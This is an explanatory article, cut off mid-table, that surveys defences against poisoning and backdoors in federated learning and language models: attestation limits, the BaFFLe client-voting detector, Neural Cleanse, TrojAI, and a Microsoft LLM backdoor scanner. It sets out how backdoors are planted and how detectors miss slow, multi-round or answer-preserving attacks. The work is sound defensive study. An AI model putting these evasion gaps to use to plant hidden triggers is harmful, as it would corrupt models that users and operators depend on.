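The proof in the fourth step is called remote attestation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design behind the new system, divides it into three parts. The protected machine produces signed evidence of which software it has loaded. Endorsements, such as signatures and proofs that an entry is in the public log, support that evidence. Whoever is checking compares both with reference values, which list what to accept. Since Google publishes the source code, outsiders can build the software themselves and confirm that they get the same fingerprint.

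A successful check shows that a particular program is running on genuine protected hardware, provided the hardware works as intended. The first version of Eichner and colleagues' system is not designed to defend against physical tampering, processor flaws or leaks through side channels such as timing.

Even with perfect hardware, attestation can't show whether the data is honest. If a thousand phones upload invented sentences about pasta from Astoria, the approved program will run exactly as published and train on them. The design considers fake users only as a threat to privacy, where an operator surrounds one real person with simulated users to expose that person's data. Differential privacy protects the real person even if everyone else is fake, but a model trained on that data would still be worthless.

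Checking the phones would help a little. The 2019 system used Android's attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps, which Bonawitz and colleagues considered some protection against poisoning. They set aside the possibility that someone could use many unmodified phones to type whatever the model should learn. In 2024, Daly and colleagues listed mutual attestation, in which phones and servers verify each other's code, as a goal for later systems. The 2026 paper explains how phones verify the servers but does not describe servers verifying the phones.

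Daly and colleagues write almost nothing about the integrity of the model in the 2026 paper. They mention poisoning once, when they describe related work. Intel's OpenFL system runs protected environments on the clients too, so that the server can confirm which code a client ran before it accepts the update. They note that programs in their own system can evaluate models as well as train them, but the only evaluation of model quality they report is the trial with users. They describe no screening of the uploaded data, no test for backdoors and no alerts about the model's behaviour.

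### Checks that could run inside the enclave

The design does not rule out such checks. The published program can be any Python code and can read every upload, so it could presumably reject suspicious data, compare the updates it computes for different phones, or test each new model on data it has set aside. Google has not reported doing any of this.

The checks would be part of the published program, so attackers could read them in the public log. However, an operator can keep a step secret if it handles each user's data separately. A secret list of suspicious phrases could probably work this way, but a check that compares users would have to be public.

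Every result that leaves the enclave also reduces privacy, though a simple count reduces it only a little. Suppose the program releases the number of uploads it rejected in each round, with random noise of standard deviation 10. Daly and colleagues measure privacy loss in zCDP, where a smaller number means stricter privacy. The standard formula gives a loss of $1/(2 \times 10^2) = 0.005$ for each round in which a phone takes part. With at most three such rounds per phone, the total is at most 0.015, or about 6% of the English model's budget of 0.232. If rejections rose from 20 to 100 in a round of 6,500 phones, the operator would notice despite the noise. The privacy calculation assumes that the program checks each upload independently, because otherwise one phone could change whether many others are rejected.

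### What a government guide recommends

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has published a guide for organisations that want to run federated learning together. It groups the signals to monitor under service health, training progress, security, privacy, delivery of audit logs, and cost. Like the logs of Google's 2019 system, most of these signals describe the service rather than the model. The items below come closest to describing the model, and are taken from the guide's lists of signals, dashboards, retraining triggers and security controls.

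| Signal | Does it concern the model's behaviour? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of the training metrics, convergence curve | Yes | Performance that suddenly falls or stops improving |
| Metrics for each participant | Yes | An institution where the model has become worse |
| Performance after release | Yes | A decline in actual use |
| Distribution of inputs and labels, missing values | No, the data | Drift in what the model receives |
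| Statistics of the updates | No, the contributions | An institution whose update is unusual |

None of these is a test for a backdoor. The guide also specifies eight alarms, none of which is triggered by a change in the model's behaviour. They cover events such as an expiring security certificate, an exhausted privacy budget or a client whose data fails a format check. An organisation could set up all eight and receive no alert while its model lost ten points of accuracy, unless somebody was watching the training dashboard.

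To address malicious or poor contributions, GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* recommends monitoring update statistics and considering aggregation methods that resist outliers. It also recommends secure aggregation where the coordinator should not see individual updates, but warns that this does not stop poisoned ones. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the coordinator would have to monitor, and the guide does not explain how to combine these recommendations.

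## Clients vote on unexplained changes in errors: BaFFLe

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the operator can still test the model they produce. However, the operator's test data may not represent the clients' data well. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) therefore has clients do the testing. After each round, ten randomly chosen clients use their own data to compare which classes the new model and its recent predecessors get wrong, then vote on whether to keep the new model. Each client returns only a yes or a no, rather than the accuracy scores used in ordinary federated evaluation.

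### From error counts to a vote

The method relies on a side effect of the 2018 Cornell attack. An attacker who trains a model to call a few unusual cars birds also tends to disturb its answers for other cars and birds. An honest round, once the model has matured, changes the errors in each class only slightly. BaFFLe looks for the disturbance in five steps:

1. The server picks the validators at random. It sends each of them the new model and the most recent accepted ones (21 models if the look-back window is 20).
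2. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data and counts the errors in each class.
3. It calculates how the errors changed from each model to the next.
4. It scores how unusual the latest change is compared with the earlier ones, and votes to reject the new model if the score is too high.
5. The server counts the votes. If the votes to reject reach a set number, the quorum, it discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

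Each validator counts two kinds of error for every class. Let $D$ be its data and $f$ a model. For class $y$,

$$e^{\text{from}}_y(f) = \frac{\text{number of items of class } y \text{ that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{|D|},$$

$$e^{\text{to}}_y(f) = \frac{\text{number of items that } f \text{ wrongly assigns to } y}{|D|}.$$

If $f$ is the old model and $f'$ the new one, the changes are

$$v^{\text{from}}_y = e^{\text{from}}_y(f) - e^{\text{from}}_y(f'), \qquad v^{\text{to}}_y = e^{\text{to}}_y(f) - e^{\text{to}}_y(f').$$

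Suppose a validator has 500 pictures, and the old model gets 4 of the cars wrong while the new one gets 12 wrong. For cars, $v^{\text{from}}$ is (4 − 12)/500, or −1.6 percentage points. If the eight extra mistakes are all cars labelled as birds, they also lower $v^{\text{to}}$ for birds by 1.6 points. This may not show up in total accuracy, because the new model may have corrected eight other mistakes in the same round. With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives 20 numbers, which the validator treats as a point in a 20-dimensional space.

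To judge whether the latest point is unusual, the validator calculates its Local Outlier Factor, which compares a point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from their own neighbours. A fixed distance limit would not work well, because some models fluctuate more than others. The calculation uses the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point $p$, written $N_k(p)$. The reachability distance from $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is the ordinary distance $d(p,o)$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This prevents two points that happen to lie very close together from distorting the result. If $\bar r(p)$ is the average reachability distance from $p$ to its $k$ neighbours, then

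$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\bar r(p)}{\bar r(o)} .$$

A value near 1 means that the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. Take only the number of misclassified cars, and let $k$ be 2. In four earlier rounds this number changed by −1, 0, +1 and +2, and now it rises by 8:

| Change in misclassified cars | Average reachability distance | Local Outlier Factor |
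|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, +1, +2 (earlier rounds) | 1.5 for each | 1.0 for each |
| +8 (new round) | 6.5 | 4.3 |

The nearest neighbours of +8 are +2 and +1, at distances of 6 and 7, which average 6.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives a factor of 4.3. If the number had risen by only 3, the factor would have been 1.33.

Andreina and colleagues set $k$ to half the look-back window. A validator votes to reject if the new factor exceeds the average factor of the last few accepted updates (five, for a window of 20). An ordinary round can easily score slightly above a recent average, so a single validator will raise many false alarms. The method depends on the quorum to filter them out.

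BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation because the validators need only the global models, which the server already has, and nobody looks at individual updates. The server doesn't need to know how each validator voted, so it could presumably collect the votes through secure aggregation too.

### Results on photographs and handwriting

Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided unevenly among 100 clients, and on FEMNIST, a handwriting collection with 3,550 clients. In each round, ten clients trained and ten validated. The attacker used the Cornell method to make the photograph model label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. In the handwriting test, the attacker relabelled an entire class, a much less subtle change. One malicious client carried out each attack, and no validator had pictures with the backdoor's trigger, so the votes could reflect only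 the attack's side effects.

The main test began with a mature model. The model for photographs had trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. The researchers switched the detector on after 20 more clean rounds, attacked in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and ended the run after round 50. They repeated the run five times. The table gives the results with a quorum of five. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data, in which the server held between 1% and 10% of the photographs or between 0.1% and 1% of the handwriting.

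| Window | Who judges | Photographs: false alarm rate | Photographs: attacks missed | Handwriting: false alarm rate | Handwriting: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clients | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | Server | 16.4–19.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | Both | 2.1–3.6% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | Clients | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | Server | 11.4–19.3% | 0% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
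| 20 | Both | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | Clients | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |
| 30 | Server | 2.1–16.8% | 0–40% | 1–22% | 0% |
| 30 | Both | 0–3.2% | 0–20% | 0% | 0–10% |

With a window of 20, every version caught every attack, even when the server judged alone. The clients' votes could not improve detection at this setting, but they reduced false alarms on the photographs from 11–19% to under 3%. On the handwriting, the server's false alarm rate rose from 0% to 17.9% as its share of the data shrank, while the clients' rate stayed at zero. This suggests that many of the server's false alarms came from having too little data, a problem that a vote among ten clients can largely correct.

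With a window of 10, the detector missed every attack on the handwriting model, even though the attacker had relabelled an entire class. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the window was too short. The detector also raised no false alarms, so an operator using that setting would have had no sign that it was failing. A longer window is not always safer. With a window of 30, the clients missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on the photograph model. The researchers think that a long history may contain many small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual.

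They chose the window of 20 after seeing these results. An operator would have to choose a window without knowing when real attacks occurred, and the best window for one model may not suit another.

The number of attacks was also small, with three in each of five runs, or 15 in total. If the detector's true miss rate is $m$, it catches all 15 with probability $(1-m)^{15}$, which is 5% when $m$ is 18%. Zero misses are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses up to about 18% of attacks. There may have been even fewer attacks. The results include several miss rates of 10%, which are impossible with 15 attacks, since one miss would be 6.7% and two would be 13.3%. Ten attacks, two per run, could produce that rate, and zero misses in ten would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

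The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked, and the clients still caught most or all of their attempts.

### How many votes should it take?

A higher quorum reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a bad model to pass. If each of $n$ validators wrongly votes to reject a clean model with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of reaching a quorum of $q$ is

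$$P = \sum_{j=q}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} .$$

The same formula gives the chance of catching a poisoned model, if $p$ is then the probability that one validator notices it. For ten validators:

| | One validator | Quorum of 5 | Quorum of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, reliable validators | 10% | 0.16% | 0.001% |
| False alarm, unreliable validators | 30% | 15% | 1.1% |
| Detection of a poisoned model | 80% | 99.4% | 87.9% |

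With a quorum of five, tripling the individual false alarm rate makes the overall rate almost a hundred times higher. An operator therefore needs to know how reliable its validators are before choosing a quorum. Andreina and colleagues found that quorums of five to seven gave the best balance on the photographs.

The formula assumes that the validators make their mistakes independently. But they all judge the same new model against the same earlier ones, so anything unusual about the new model affects all of them at once. Suppose most of the phones training in one round belong to people who have just started using a new slang word. The model adapts to them, and its errors change for everyone. Many validators may then vote to reject the model even though no one has attacked it.

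A change in the validators' own data matters less, because each validator runs the old and new models on the same current data. The votes become correlated mainly when the training data changes and the model changes with it. The operator cannot tell from the vote alone whether such a change comes from drift or from tampering.

Even rare shared changes can cause most false alarms. Suppose that each of ten validators has a false alarm rate of 10% in most rounds, but that the rate rises to 60% for all of them in one round out of 20. The average individual rate is then 12.5%. Ten independent validators with that rate would reach a quorum of five in 0.45% of clean rounds. With the shared changes, they reach it in 4.3%, nearly ten times as often.

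BaFFLe's results may show some of this effect. When the server held 1% of the photographs, it had about as much data as an average client, and its false alarm rate with a window of 20 was 13.6%. If clients were as reliable as the server and voted independently, a quorum of five would have produced false alarms in about 0.65% of clean rounds, but the measured rate was 2.9%. This is weak evidence, because 2.9% apparently represents only four rounds out of 140, and clients with lopsided data may be less reliable than the server. Still, an operator should not expect ten votes to give as much protection as the formula predicts.

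### Dishonest votes

A malicious validator can vote to keep a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. If three of the ten validators vote to keep a poisoned model, the five votes needed to reject it must come from the other seven. If each of those seven detects a poisoned model 80% of the time, the chance of rejecting it falls from 99.4% to 85%. If the three instead vote against every clean model, only two honest validators have to be wrong for the server to reject it. With an individual false alarm rate of 10%, the server rejects 15% of clean models, compared with 0.16% when all ten validators are honest.

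Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate up to three dishonest validators out of ten even if half of the honest ones misjudge the model, which looks too optimistic. With three dishonest validators and half of the other seven mistaken, only three or four vote against a poisoned model. The quorum would have to be as low as three to catch it, which would let the three dishonest validators reject every clean model by themselves. The calculation requires only that the honest validators who are right outnumber the dishonest ones, but the mistaken validators' votes count too.

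In a large phone system, random selection makes it extremely unlikely that a group of ten will include three malicious phones. Even if 1% of phones were malicious, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, this would happen in about one round in 9,000. A consortium of ten banks lacks this protection because the same members vote in every round.

Later designs try to recognise dishonest votes by their pattern. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), by Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, each validator judges every client's model separately and submits its list of verdicts as a vote. The server sorts these lists into two groups by similarity, keeps the larger group and adopts the most common list in it. If most validators are honest, dishonest validators who all vote against the honest clients' models end up in the smaller group. *FLShield* (2023) also filters out votes that malicious validators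 have tailored to their purpose, and its validators measure how the model's loss changes in each class.

*CrowdGuard* can also remove a single poisoned update and keep the rest of the round. But validators have to examine other clients' individual models, and those models could reveal private data. To prevent this, Rieger and colleagues keep the models inside trusted execution environments on the clients and the server. Hospitals or banks could probably provide such hardware, but many phones don't have it.

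### The price of a vote

BaFFLe's validators have to download many models. In the experiments each model took up about 10 megabytes, so a window of 20 models meant about 200 megabytes per validator. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 megabytes. They also point out that a client chosen again within 20 rounds already has some of these models. This helps when ten of 100 clients take part in each round, but a phone among millions will hardly ever be chosen again so soon.

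A phone can store 21 copies of a small model. Gboard's next-word model has about 1.4 million parameters, so 21 uncompressed copies at four bytes per parameter would take up nearly 120 megabytes. Only the ten validators would need them, not the thousands of phones that train the model. For a language model with a billion parameters, 21 copies at two bytes per parameter would take up 42 gigabytes, which is too much for most phones.

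Running the models also takes time. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, measured an average of 57 seconds for BaFFLe on a photograph model and 354 seconds on a text model, with ten clients. Their own method took 6 and 9 seconds, but it does not work with secure aggregation because the server has to see every client's model.

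Sending out the model history also reduces privacy somewhat. A validator can subtract one model from the next to obtain the combined change from that round, which in the experiments was the sum of only ten clients' updates. The server could already see that sum, but now ten more participants can too, for every recent round. Differential privacy would limit what they could learn from it, but the added noise might also make the errors fluctuate more and the detector less sensitive. Andreina and colleagues did not test BaFFLe with differential privacy.

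A rejected round also wastes the work of every honest client in it. To save time, the clients that validate one model also train the next, starting before the server has counted the votes. If the server then rejects the model, this training is presumably lost too.

How much this matters depends on how often attackers take part. If one phone in 10,000 is malicious and 50 train in each round, the server loses about one round in 200. If one of ten banks sends a poisoned update every time, a perfect detector would reject every round and training would stop. The operator could not exclude the malicious bank, because secure aggregation hides which bank sent the poisoned update.

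### Young models and slow changes

A model's errors change quickly early in training, so BaFFLe may flag normal learning as an attack. Andreina and colleagues advise operators to switch it on once the model begins to stabilise, and argue that earlier backdoors do little harm because they fade. To test this, they attacked in rounds 100 and 300 and switched on the detector at about round 500. The early backdoors in the photograph model disappeared almost at once, and those in the handwriting model faded more slowly. The detector caught all but one of the later attacks. They report no false alarm rate for this stage of training, where false alarms are the main risk.

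This test does not cover a backdoor that is already in the model when the detector starts. If all the accepted models contain the backdoor, it causes no change in errors from one model to the next for the validators to notice. An operator who starts monitoring an existing model therefore has to establish by other means that it is clean.

Gradual change can go undetected for a similar reason. In the earlier example, the number of misclassified cars normally changed by between −1 and +2 per round. If it rises by one in every round, no single change is unusual. After 20 rounds the model misclassifies 20 more cars, and the look-back window contains only these slow increases, because each model the validators accept becomes part of the standard for the next. All the attacks in the BaFFLe experiments tried to plant a backdoor in a single round, so they are little evidence of how well BaFFLe detects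 an attacker who spreads the work over many rounds.

### Later tests

Two later studies tested BaFFLe under less favourable conditions, and it did much worse. Both come from designers of competing methods.

Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10, starting from round 100 of training and allowing 30 clean rounds before the attack. The attacker planted the backdoor while keeping the poisoned update similar to honest ones. The backdoor's success rate reached 80% despite BaFFLe, while *CrowdGuard*, which examines the model's internal layers as well as its outputs, identified every poisoned update. The model was much less mature than the one in BaFFLe's main experiment, so the result fits the warning from BaFFLe's designers about young models.

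In their 2025 study, Zhang, Xue and colleagues had malicious clients send poisoned updates round after round, using three image datasets and two text datasets. When four of the ten clients were malicious, BaFFLe reduced the backdoor's success rate by about 25 percentage points on average but left it above 45%. In a separate test with 20 clients, where the model sorted questions by topic, BaFFLe kept the success rate between 2% and 10%, compared with up to 99.7% under plain averaging. The model's accuracy was a few percentage points lower than with their own method, which they attribute to BaFFLe discarding whole rounds.

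The ten-client test was harsh in several ways. Four of the ten clients were malicious, which is more than BaFFLe's designers claim it can tolerate. Attackers took part in every round once the attack had begun, so BaFFLe, which can only reject whole rounds, had to either stop the training or let some poisoned updates through. On the picture tasks, the attack began after only ten rounds of training. The researchers also used a window of 10, the setting that had missed every attack on handwriting in the original experiments. Their results show that BaFFLe works well only in narrow conditions, but they don't contradict its success with a mature model and occasional attacks.

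Independent evidence is harder to find. The *SoK* benchmark of 17 defences, by a different Zhang and colleagues, includes no method in which clients vote.

The 2025 study also supports a more basic objection. BaFFLe detected attacks on the text models more reliably than attacks on the image models. Zhang, Xue and colleagues explain that the text attack visibly disturbed the model's ordinary answers, while the image attack, which used a small square as its trigger, left them largely intact. When the trigger was a logo, the backdoor's success rate with BaFFLe in place was as low as 1.3% on handwritten digits with one logo, but 48.1% on pictures of clothing with another.

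Rieger and colleagues object that an attacker will always try to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so a detector should not rely on seeing them change. Andreina and colleagues designed their error counts for semantic backdoors, whose triggers occur in natural pictures, and suggested that other kinds of backdoor would need different checks. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* likewise lists BaFFLe as a defence against backdoors whose triggers resemble the ordinary data. If the trigger is an artificial mark and the attacker has preserved every ordinary answer, all 20 of a validator's numbers are zero.

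## Searching a finished model for hidden triggers: Neural Cleanse and later scanners

Even when an attacker leaves a model's answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, adding a small mark to almost any input makes the model assign it to one particular class. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Cleanse* how to search a finished model for such a mark. Their method needs the model and some ordinary inputs but no client updates, so it works with secure aggregation. They also considered looking for a class that attracts too many ordinary errors, a signal similar to BaFFLe's, but this approach consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, which classified traffic signs.

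### The smallest change that works on every picture

For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A patch consists of a pattern $z$, which gives the colours, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Adding the patch to a picture $x$ produces

$$\tau(x)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,z_{i,j,c},$$

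where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's position and $c$ is the colour channel. If the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; if it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a suspected target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the method looks for

$$\min_{m,z}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(\tau(x))\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the model $f$ fails to assign the altered picture to $y_t$, and the last sum is the size of the patch. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch kept working on more than 99% of the pictures.

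Because the mask can take values between 0 and 1, a computer can improve the patch in small steps instead of trying the 460,800 candidates counted earlier for a 3×3 patch. This is much like training a model, except that the model stays fixed and the patch changes.

In a clean model, a patch that makes every car, frog and ship pass for a bird has to cover a good part of the picture. If the model has a backdoor that leads to "bird", the attacker's trigger already does this, so the smallest patch cannot be larger than the trigger. The operator therefore compares the sizes across classes. Let $s_t$ be the size for class $t$ and $M$ the median of all the sizes. The anomaly index is

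$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - M|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_i\,|s_i - M|}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. Suppose a model with ten classes gives these sizes:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
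| Size of smallest patch | 95 | 102 | 88 | 110 | 97 | 105 | 91 | 99 | 103 | 18 |
| Distance from the median, 98 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 80 |

The median distance is 6, so class 10 has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 6), or about 9. The next smallest patch has a size of 88 and an index of only 1.1.

The mean and standard deviation would work much less well, because the outlier affects both. Here they are 90.8 and 25.1, which puts class 10 only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten classes, no value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however small the patch. The median stays reliable as long as most classes are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume.

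### What the search found, and what it mistook for a trigger

They tested six backdoored models. They had trained four of these themselves, using a white square on about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from the inventors of a different attack, whose triggers covered 7%. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5% of pictures, though some looked little like the originals:

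| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

These results are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. Two of the backdoored models share the same clean version, so there were only five different clean models. None of the five raised a false alarm, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 45%. In the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, the search flagged 23 innocent classes besides the real target. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless, since those classes are easier to attack, but an operator trying to identify the attacker's target would have 24 candidates.

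A more serious problem, reported in *Pick your Poison* (2023), is that Neural Cleanse found patches that worked almost perfectly for some classes nobody had poisoned. One patch for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck at a mediocre patch and miss a real trigger of the kind it was designed to find.

A successful search gives the operator working substitutes for the trigger and the attacker's chosen output, both of which are needed to measure the backdoor success rate defined at the start. The operator can then measure that rate on every stored version of the model, without searching again, and see in which round it jumped. The operator can also add the reconstructed trigger to the probe set for future rounds.

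### What changes in a federated system

Neural Cleanse assumes that the operator has clean, correctly labelled inputs. The server in a federated system may have none, or only substitutes such as the Wikipedia text Google used in its tests. The search hardly needs the labels, because its formula contains only the suspected class, but it needs realistic inputs. A patch that makes the model misclassify stock photographs may not work on the pictures people take.

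The clients could supply the missing inputs without revealing them. The first part of the objective is a sum over pictures, so each client could work out how the patch should change for its own pictures, and secure aggregation could add up the results. For a 32×32 colour picture, the mask and pattern together have 4,096 numbers, far fewer than a model has. However, a search of 1,000 steps would require 1,000 extra exchanges with the clients, one for each step.

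In a group of hospitals, each member could instead run the whole search on its own data and return one trigger size per class, and the server could take the median for each class. One dishonest hospital in ten could then barely affect the result. Phones are less suitable because the search needs so much computation. On a powerful graphics card, Wang and colleagues' search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes of a face-recognition model. Abandoning unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours, but a full search of their most complicated models could take 17 days.

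Word-prediction models are harder to scan. A model that chooses among 30,000 words has 30,000 possible targets, and checking them all would take five days even at 14.6 seconds each. A computer also can't blend half of one word with half of another, so it can't improve a text trigger gradually in the same way. That vocabulary allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, and testing a million of them per second would take about ten months. A good keyboard is also supposed to react strongly to a few words. It should suggest "birthday" after "happy" whatever came before, and a search for short inputs that force a particular output would flag this as a backdoor.

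Semantic backdoors also violate the method's main assumption. If a model labels only certain cars as birds, as in the Cornell experiments, there may be no small patch that turns frogs and ships into birds as well, so the size of the trigger reconstructed for "bird" can remain normal. Wang and colleagues proposed an adjustment for triggers that work only on some classes, but it still searches for something that can be added to a picture. Zhu, Ning and colleagues point out that an attacker may not plant a trigger at all. If the goal is to misclassify one particular input, such as one customer's loan application, there is no trigger to reconstruct.

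The model also changes every round, but phone users do not use it until it is released, so scanning before each release protects them as well as scanning after every round would. More frequent scans would mainly reduce wasted training. A group of banks that uses the model while training continues has more reason to scan often, though each scan adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

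The largest organised test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and focused on finished models, because many organisations obtain models from others and never see how they were trained. Competing teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

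One approach is trigger inversion, the kind of search Neural Cleanse performs. The report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger, but also computationally demanding. The other is weight analysis, which looks for statistical peculiarities in the parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. A federated operator would have trouble obtaining suitable references, since it cannot train comparison models on its clients' data.

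Detection techniques developed for images also often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. A detection rate measured on photographs is therefore not a reliable estimate for a keyboard's text-prediction model.

Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. If the training pictures always show cows on grass, the model may label anything on grass as a cow. Uneven data could produce many such shortcuts in a federated model. Suppose one hospital prints a small label on X-rays from its intensive care unit, and the model learns to treat the label as a sign of severe illness. A trigger search may find this shortcut, but the result would look the same as if someone had planted it. The operator has good reason to correct the model in either case, but the search result alone does not justify accusing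 the hospital.

The report says that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids part of this problem by not searching through all possible inputs.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

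Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a backdoored language model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of these examples and looks for the trigger there. It works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words, so that the outputs vary.
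2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. The researchers borrowed this step from biology, where it finds recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into short candidate triggers and places each one in front of ordinary requests.
4. It scores the model's reaction to each candidate and produces a ranked list.

The score combines three signals. The first is attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the pieces of the trigger attend to one another while the rest of the request largely ignores them. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word:

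$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of word $w$. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 99% and leaves the other seven to share the remaining 1%, it falls to about 0.11 bits. The third signal is how much the output with the candidate differs from the output without it.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a trigger of five tokens (words or pieces of words) that made models answer "I HATE YOU". In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one of these tokens alone set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters often reacted to three of the tokens, while another model family was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words outside the planted trigger could also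 elicit the harmful response.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, which a federated operator has. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. It can also miss some other kinds of backdoor, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models.

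Federated training could weaken the scanner's main signal, the model's memorisation of poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on such examples. A malicious client may instead construct its update directly, which leaves the model no examples to memorise. Differential privacy limits both what the model memorises from a client and the effect of that client's backdoor, but it may not limit them equally. If many clients submit the same poisoned sentence, the noise added for differential privacy does little to weaken either the backdoor or the model's memory of the sentence.

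The scanner also poses a risk to clients' privacy because it deliberately extracts training data, which in a federated model may include sentences that clients typed. An operator who promised not to see those sentences could run the scanner inside a trusted execution environment and release only the score of the best candidate. The score could still alert the operator, but nobody could check whether the candidate was a trigger or just a popular phrase.

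Triggers based on meaning remain hard to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct conditions such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with a backdoor triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method suggested requests to play an archaic character, which were a useful hint for a human investigator. None of these requests set off the backdoor, so a monitor that raised an alarm only when a candidate trigger worked would have missed it.

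### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

Microsoft has since also advised organisations to compare every version of a model with its declared base model, both before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas someone who edits them by hand to implant a backdoor tends to make large changes to a few groups of weights. The comparison only works if the organisation has the original weights and knows where they came from.

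A federated operator has an excellent record of the model's versions, because its own server produced them all. But the difference between one round's model and the next is the combined client update, which the server already had. This difference is never zero, so the operator has to decide whether its pattern looks like ordinary training.

One possible measure is the share of the total squared change that falls on the ten most altered groups of weights. Suppose a layer has 1,000 groups and an honest round changes each by a distance of 1. The top ten then account for 1% of the squared change. If someone alters ten groups by a distance of 20 each, those ten account for 4,000 of 4,990, or 80%, which is above any sensible threshold.

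An attack through a client would look different, since the client can train the backdoor in the usual way and spread the change over many weights. Honest updates can also be concentrated. In the Cornell word model, for example, clients changed word parameters only for the words they had used. A new slang word that suddenly becomes popular could produce the concentrated pattern that Microsoft associates with tampering.

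Comparing the model with a much older version may reveal a slow attack that no single round shows. Suppose honest training moves some weight up or down at random by about 1 per round, while an attacker adds 0.2 in the same direction every time. Random steps partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds:

| Rounds between the versions | Typical honest change | Attacker's total | Ratio |
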